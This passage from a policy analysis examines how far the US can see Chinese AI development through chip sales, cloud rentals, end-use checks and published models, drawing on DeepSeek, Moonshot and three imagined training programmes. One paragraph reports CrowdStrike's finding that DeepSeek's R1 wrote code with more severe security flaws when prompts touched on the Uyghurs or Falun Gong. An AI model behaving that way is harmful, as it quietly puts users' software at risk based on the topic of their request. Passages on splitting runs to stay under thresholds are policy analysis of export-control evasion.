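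The House committee's 2026 report repeats the Blackwell allegation, but its evidence is the Information and Reuters stories plus a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the Inner Mongolia site. The committee recommended that Congress direct BIS to evaluate DeepSeek for the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved the listing but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

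### What V4 added

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't identify the chips used for the main training run, but it describes training software written for Nvidia hardware. One passage explains how DeepSeek made the backward pass give identical results every time by reserving memory for each "stream multiprocessor", a processing block in an Nvidia chip. DeepSeek had therefore not removed every sign of American chips. The passage would fit H800s, which Nvidia says DeepSeek acquired lawfully, as well as Blackwells.

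The smuggling story is plausible given the size of V4-Pro's main training run, but DeepSeek could also have done the run on chips it had already disclosed. The run took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Five thousand Blackwells could have done that in 65 days at 35% of peak, even if they were no faster than H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek had disclosed could have done it in a little over five months, and sixteen months passed between V3 and V4. The total leaves out V4-Flash, reinforcement learning and failed experiments, which would have needed more chips or more time. An analyst who knew only the published figures would have had no reason to suspect undisclosed chips.

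News reports disagree about Huawei's part in training V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports a narrower statement from Huawei, that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. Flash has 13 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or a fifth of the main training for both models. So if DeepSeek used Huawei's chips only for Flash, it did at least four fifths of the main training on Nvidia's. Quartz (2026) noted that nobody outside knew the actual split.

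The official's second prediction came at least partly true within two months. This suggests the government had good information about DeepSeek's publicity plans. It is weak evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells, because a company that had trained on Huawei chips would also have said so.

Later evidence suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for most of the work. In September, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. If DeepSeek was still waiting for them, it probably hadn't relied on Huawei for V4. The South China Morning Post also reported that China's leading models still depended on American chips for training.

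### Huawei chips in late 2026

DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips for inference is much better documented. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and updated it on 17 October. The model has 552 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active when it reads text and about 16 billion when it writes. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) and Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) report that on 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips for its own customers. Anyone with the chips can now test the software, but that won't show how much of DeepSeek's service runs on it.

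Evidence of training on Huawei chips is thinner. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes a group, including Huawei, that post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines a model after it has learned to predict text. The July paper *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training of the V4 models on Huawei machines. Post-training on these chips is a real advance for Chinese hardware, but the main training run is much larger. If a 910C matches an H100, 1,000 of them running at 35% of peak would need almost eleven months to repeat V4-Pro's main training.

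DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report of 3 November, which cited industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) puts the work in 2027, while Huxiu's article, based on earlier reporting by The Information, gives a start date of late 2026. Huxiu's contributor thinks the hard part will be keeping 10,000 chips communicating efficiently and recovering when some fail, and doesn't expect full results before 2028. American sales records wouldn't cover such a run.

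### How early each source was

The table separates documents from unnamed people's statements. The delay is the time between the event and the public's learning of it.

| Made public | What people learned | Evidence | Delay | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's paper | Over a year after the likely purchase | Nvidia agrees on the type of chip, but nobody outside has confirmed the number |
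| January 2025 | What R1 could do | Published weights | None | Outside testers |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek had H100s | Unnamed official and three other people | Unknown | Nvidia disagrees |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek was using Blackwells | Six unnamed people | None, since development was under way | One unnamed official, no document |
| January 2026 | Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help | Nvidia's internal records | Probably about a year | The records are the seller's own |
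| April 2026 | Huawei chips did part of V4-Flash's training | Huawei's statement | Unknown | DeepSeek's paper doesn't settle it |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek had sent Claude over 12 million requests | Anthropic's usage records | About two months | US agencies made similar accusations |

People who talked to journalists gave the earliest warning about Blackwells, more than four months before V4's release. None of the four sources produced it, at least in public. The official's February claim may have been based on a shipment record, an intercepted message or an informant, and outsiders can't judge it without knowing which.

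DeepSeek's published models and papers gave the first firm information about its hardware, and nearly all the information about what its models can do. The published models also allowed tests that nobody had thought of at release. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own computers and found that the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike couldn't determine why. It didn't need DeepSeek's help, but its finding came ten months after R1's release.

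Sales records helped only a little, and late. Nvidia's files showed a working relationship but have not settled how many chips DeepSeek has. No public evidence has come from the records of companies that rent out chips, although an official said that DeepSeek was looking for chips to rent. End-use checks also produced nothing and would be hard to use now. The House committee's 2026 report quotes lawmakers who say that such visits in China need advance permission, take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by Chinese security personnel. DeepSeek could probably move the servers before an officer reached Inner Mongolia.

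### Developers that publish less

Published models probably reveal less about Chinese developers in general than DeepSeek's case suggests. Alibaba, for example, kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, and even DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 but not for V4's main run.

The DeepSeek case may also make cloud records look less useful than they are, because the allegations mostly concern chips inside China, whereas other large developers rent abroad. Techzine, summarising a Financial Times report from November 2025, names Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese companies that use data centres in Southeast Asia. According to the House committee's report, ByteDance reportedly arranged for a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is more than seventeen times the number of chips DeepSeek disclosed for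 V3. An operator's contracts and bills could reveal a good deal about a cluster that size, even if ByteDance never published a paper about the models it trained there.

The DeepSeek case is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly outsiders can assess a Chinese model once its weights are public, but a poor guide to how many chips other developers have or where they train. If a developer published nothing and trained on smuggled or Chinese chips, outsiders could be left with only anonymous claims, as they are with DeepSeek's Blackwells.

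## Do sales and rentals buy visibility? The argument premise by premise

If DeepSeek did train on smuggled Blackwells, no foreign government has published a record of it. Buying or renting the chips openly would at least have created a contract. Some analysts therefore think the United States could learn about Chinese AI by supplying computing power, and some officials have defended exports by saying that chips are easy to track.

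### The case for supplying chips in order to see

People make this argument most often about rentals. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that Washington may have left cloud access unregulated because this "gives the U.S. government a window into the activities of Chinese tech companies". Tan doesn't claim that this visibility is worth the security risk, and calls its value an open question. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS, list "access to intelligence" among what the United States could lose by restricting rentals too broadly.

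For physical sales, the claim is mostly about knowing where the chips are. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that it was "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be". Nvidia mainly argues instead that access to American chips ties foreign developers to American technology, which could be true even if nobody knew what those developers were building.

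None of these people sets out the visibility argument in full. To get from an invoice to a dangerous capability, it needs five premises:

1. A sale or rental creates a record.
2. The record stays true after the chips arrive.
3. A government that knows a developer's compute also knows its training runs.
4. A government that knows about a training run also knows what the model can do.
5. The developer has no other compute that the government can't see.

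A government with a more modest aim, such as listing the companies that could do a very large training run, would not need to know what their models can do.

### What a sale or rental puts on record

Nearly every legal sale or rental creates a record, but the record usually stays in a company's files. In August 2025 Nvidia reported that customers billed in Singapore had paid it $10.1 billion in a quarter, up 80%. Outsiders could learn little from that total, but Nvidia was able to say that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the revenue from export-controlled data centre chips billed there, according to Fortune (2025). US-based customers include server makers such as Super Micro, so even that figure doesn't show who ended up with the chips.

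Rental records can be just as hard to interpret. Alibaba reaches Megaspeed's chips through a Singaporean shell company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owns, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot buy*. BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese developers rent chips only after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. By then newspapers had described some of the deals. Tan mentions INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent's $1.2 billion agreement with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s. Intelligence agencies may have known about both, but BIS's staff seem to have started late.

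Supporters can fairly reply that officials knew little because the law didn't require anyone to tell them. The November 2026 rule now makes operators with large Chinese customers apply for licences. But then the knowledge comes from the duty to report rather than from the rental itself.

### Whether the record stays true

Sacks argued that a rack of AI servers is eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so nobody can walk out with it. But smugglers don't have to move complete racks, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent half a billion dollars' worth of servers to China within weeks. Two months after Sacks spoke, Fortune (2025) cited a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. The authorities tracked only shipments already under investigation, but they would have had little need for trackers if the paperwork were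 reliable.

Location checks over the network support the premise better, at least for a Malaysian buyer whose chips must stay out of China. They would work less well for chips sold to China itself, where the question is which company has them. An H200 moved from an approved retailer to a military institute across Beijing would probably pass the check. The Institute for Security and Technology also considers the H200 licence conditions difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

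Buyers may not accept closer monitoring. In summer 2025 China's internet regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its chips. Jensen Huang replied that the H20 had "no security backdoors", as Fortune (2025) reports. A seller in this position has to persuade Washington that it can track its chips and Beijing that it can't interfere with them. Both can be true, since a location check needn't include a way to shut a chip down, but a Chinese regulator has little reason to take the seller's word for it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that each added layer of monitoring can shorten how long American companies keep their influence over Chinese AI.

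### Selling compared with renting

After delivery, the seller of a chip has no routine way to find out how the buyer uses it. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) describes sold chips as "disappearing into data centers with unknown users pursuing unknown goals". An operator that rents out chips keeps them, so it can measure a customer's usage and end the customer's access. How much a government can learn about that usage depends heavily on who the operator is.

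| | Chips sold to a company in China | Chips rented from an operator in Southeast Asia | Chips rented from an American company in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can look later | BIS, if the Chinese government agrees to a visit | The operator, and BIS if a licence requires reports | The operator, and US agencies with legal authority |
| What they can see | The machines on the day | The account name, chips and hours | The account name, chips and hours, and possibly content |
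| Who can stop the work | Only the buyer | The operator | The operator |
| Main weakness | The buyer can move or resell the chips | The account may hide the real customer | Developers with something to hide can rent elsewhere |

American cloud companies offer Washington the best view of AI development abroad. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence from these companies about foreigners abroad. The companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but they have the technical means to do so. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably know this and so prefer to rent in other countries. American cloud companies therefore probably attract few of the developers that Washington most wants to watch. US agencies wouldn't announce anything important they had learned this way, so the lack of public examples proves little.

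An operator can cut off a customer, but this power is easy to overrate. RAND argues that the United States can negotiate each time a rental contract is renewed, while a buyer replaces its chips only every three or four years. But Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity in contracts of five to seven years, so many of them would renew less often than a buyer would replace chips.

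Cutting off access also has no effect on a model the customer has already finished and downloaded. Heim and Egan propose warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a compute threshold. In a 60-day run that just reaches the threshold, the first warning would leave 30 days to act, far less time than officials took to request sales records in the Megaspeed case.

Selling chips can also reduce rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology expects demand for American cloud computing to fall if H200s become plentiful in China, because owned machines can be cheaper and are safer from changes in American policy. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues for renting from data centres in the United States instead, mostly for economic reasons. A government that wanted information would also prefer this, and would be wary of sales that drew customers away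 from those data centres.

### From compute to a training run

For large rentals, knowing how much compute a customer uses comes close to knowing about its training. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 60 days needs at least 48,000 H100s at 40% of peak performance, and would cost at least $350 million at the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour. They thought fewer than a dozen developers worked at that scale. A cloud operator would negotiate with such a customer for months and might build the cluster to the customer's design, so it would almost certainly notice a job of that size. The operator could then use its bills to estimate the size of the job to within a factor of about two.

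A developer can make this harder by dividing its work. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group pointed out that if a developer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set their threshold ten times lower. Operators would then have to screen many more universities and start-ups, and compare data across accounts to find the few that were working on the same job.

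Sales are much less informative, because they add a known number of chips to an unknown stock. By Epoch AI's estimates, China has roughly 1.5 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, lawful and smuggled chips combined. If Nvidia delivered all 750,000 of the H200s that the US had approved by May 2026, the range would rise to about 2.2 to 3.6 million. An analyst would know where the new chips first went, but the range would still be 1.3 million wide.

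That range leaves out Huawei. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the US officials' maximum. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so the 600,000-chip gap between the estimates equals about 450,000 H100s. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, that would be enough for nine simultaneous runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

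Supporters of sales could argue that legal chips would replace smuggled ones, which would shrink the unknown part as well. Some buyers would surely prefer a lawful H200 with a warranty, but many of the smuggled chips are faster Blackwells, and selling H200s would do little to reduce demand for those.

### From a training run to a capability

Compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do than it once was. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a growing share of improvements now comes from better algorithms and model designs. Zhipu's two GLM models support that view because they share a base but have very different hacking scores. Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability.

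The best defence of the premise is timing. A developer needs months to train, refine and release a very large model. If an operator reports the run when it starts, a government could have time to prepare its testers, even if nobody can yet say what the model will do. With notice, CAISI might have finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 sooner after the release.

There is no public sign that Washington had such a warning about Kimi K3. About a week after Moonshot launched the model, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused the company of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The word "likely" suggests he had evidence of access to the chips but not of the training run.

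### Compute that the observer can't see

Moonshot also shows the problem with assuming that a developer has only one source of chips. Kratsios said it had acquired servers with GB300s and accessed others in Thailand. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on a deal for 32 servers with chips that the US bars from China. Moonshot disputes the documents behind that report. If all these claims are right, Moonshot used at least three routes, and only the Thai one involved an operator outside China that an American investigator might be able to question.

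Beijing encourages this kind of mixture. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, reports that the Chinese government told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. The government also reportedly told AI developers to use Chinese chips for inference, while it considered allowing H200s for advanced research. If developers followed that advice, licensed H200s would go mainly to research and training, so sales would be better evidence of training than they are now. But the developers' inference would be out of sight, and the Chinese government could change the mixture at any time.

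The opposite worry is that refusing to sell chips increases the amount of AI development the United States can't see. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that American-imposed scarcity will lead to more AI investment within China. Work done there on Huawei chips leaves no American record.

The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* replies that China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, starting long before the 2022 controls, and that renewed Nvidia sales wouldn't make it slow down. It also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and reports that DeepSeek had persistent trouble training on Chinese chips.

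Both sides are partly right. Controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy Huawei's chips. But the Chinese government told companies to hold off on buying H200s even after Washington approved the sales, so allowing American sales doesn't reliably keep companies from switching to Huawei. As with rentals, how much visibility the US loses by denying sales depends mainly on how many good chips China can make.

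### The price of the information

Chip sales create a record for BIS, but they also give developers computing power. In 90 days at 35% of peak, 750,000 H200s could perform about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, enough for twenty runs of 10<sup>26</sup> or nearly a hundred of K3's estimated size. In return, BIS would learn the buyers' names, the number of chips and who is expected to use them remotely. Evaluators can already learn more than that about K3 by downloading it, without giving its developer more computing power.

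AI Frontiers puts the American lead in total computing power at roughly ten to one and would let sales narrow it only slightly. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, wants to stop sales whenever the ratio falls below ten to one. Both policies require a good estimate of China's computing power before anyone sells a chip, so sales can't be the main source of the information a government needs to decide how many to sell. AI Frontiers notes that American spy agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial intelligence.

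American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* predicts that export controls will slow China's progress rather than stop it, as Cold War controls slowed the Soviet bloc. An official who accepts that has to choose between faster Chinese progress with some records of it and slower progress with fewer. The records would have to let the official do something useful, such as warn companies before a dangerous model came out. A licence to sell H200s doesn't make that possible, but renting out computing power might, if the operator had to report large runs as they started and the government could act within weeks.

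### Three imagined programmes

To see the differences, suppose three developers start projects in 2027, after the November 2026 rule has taken full effect.

- **A frontier run in China.** A developer trains a general model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days on Huawei 910Cs in its own data centre. At 35% of peak it needs about 49,000 of them.
- **A rented run in Southeast Asia.** A Chinese developer rents 20,000 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days and trains a model with about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.
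- **A small biology model.** A laboratory uses 256 H100s, in 32 servers, to train a model on DNA sequences. At 35% of peak it reaches 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 13 days.

| Source | Programme | What an outside government sees | When | How easily the developer can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | Frontier run in China | No sales; perhaps imported parts | Months or years later | No effort needed |
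| Chip shipments | Rented run | The operator's order and, on a licence application, its Chinese customers | Before new chips arrive | Fairly hard under its own name, easier through a front company |
| Chip shipments | Biology model | At most a small order | At the sale | Very easily |
| End-use checks | Frontier run in China | Nothing | Never | No effort needed |
| End-use checks | Rented run | The machines and perhaps a customer list | On the day of a visit, possibly years apart | The chips with difficulty, the user easily |
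| End-use checks | Biology model | 32 servers, if anyone visits | By chance | Very easily |
| Cloud records | Frontier run in China | Nothing about the run; perhaps requests to American models | Weeks or months later | Easily |
| Cloud records | Rented run | Chips, hours and a good estimate of total FLOP | During the run for the operator, later for a government | The size with difficulty, the customer more easily |
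| Cloud records | Biology model | If rented, an account name and a small bill | During the run, for the operator only | Easily |
| Published models | Frontier run in China | The design and most capabilities | On release, with official tests weeks later | By not publishing |
| Published models | Rented run | The design and most capabilities | On release, with official tests weeks later | By not publishing |
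| Published models | Biology model | The design, with real abilities uncertain | On release, with laboratory tests much later | By not publishing |

American sales records don't cover the frontier run in China because no American chips were sold for it. The 49,000 Huawei chips would be about a quarter of what US officials thought Huawei could make in 2025, but only a sixteenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate, so even a good estimate of Huawei's output wouldn't reveal the run. Imported memory or chip dies might give a clue, as they did with TSMC, but investigators usually trace them long afterwards. BIS has no American shipment to follow to the site, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to let its staff in. If each chip drew as much power as an H100 in its server, the building would need about 60 megawatts before cooling. Satellites could find it but wouldn't show what it was for.

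The developer keeps its own usage records. American model companies might notice it collecting their models' answers for distillation, as Anthropic did with DeepSeek. Once the developer published the weights, evaluators could study the model as thoroughly as they have studied K3. If it kept the weights private, evaluators could test only whatever service it sold, and if it sold none, the only warning might come from an informant or an intercepted message.

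The rented run leaves the most evidence. With 20,000 H100s, the operator is far above the new licensing threshold, and its licence application should name the Chinese customer, unless the customer has hidden its ownership well. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it would make the customers' share easier to check, though an operator might also do it to keep that share below the threshold.

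A visiting officer could ask to see the customer accounts, and location checks could cover the weeks between visits, but neither would reveal a training run. Watching construction from outside doesn't identify the tenant. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centres site by site, found about three gigawatts of capacity under construction in Malaysia by January 2025. The 20,000 H100s would use less than 1% of that capacity.

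The operator's bill would give outsiders the best estimate of the run's size, but a government would see it promptly only if the licence required regular reports. The finished model could be tested on the same terms as any other, and the developer could leave the Malaysian data centre out of its technical report.

The biology model barely appears in the records. An order for 32 servers is ordinary, and dealers inside China have handled orders of about that size. An officer who saw the machines couldn't tell them from servers at a bank. If the laboratory rented instead, 13 days of computing would cost about $160,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Heim and Egan noted that customers usually had to negotiate with an operator only when they wanted more than 512 chips, so the laboratory might not have to negotiate. The rental would also be well below the licensing threshold. The operator's readings might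 show that the customer was training a model, but not what kind. Heim and Egan also suggested collecting regional totals of small rentals every six months, but 80,000 chip-hours would be too few to stand out in them.

Publication is the best source of information about the biology model, because many biologists want colleagues to use their work. Evaluators could read its design immediately, as with Evo 2, but would have to wait for laboratory tests to learn what it can do. A laboratory hiding its work would publish nothing, and the first sign might come from something unrelated to chips, such as the grant application for virus research that someone asked Claude to help write in May 2026.
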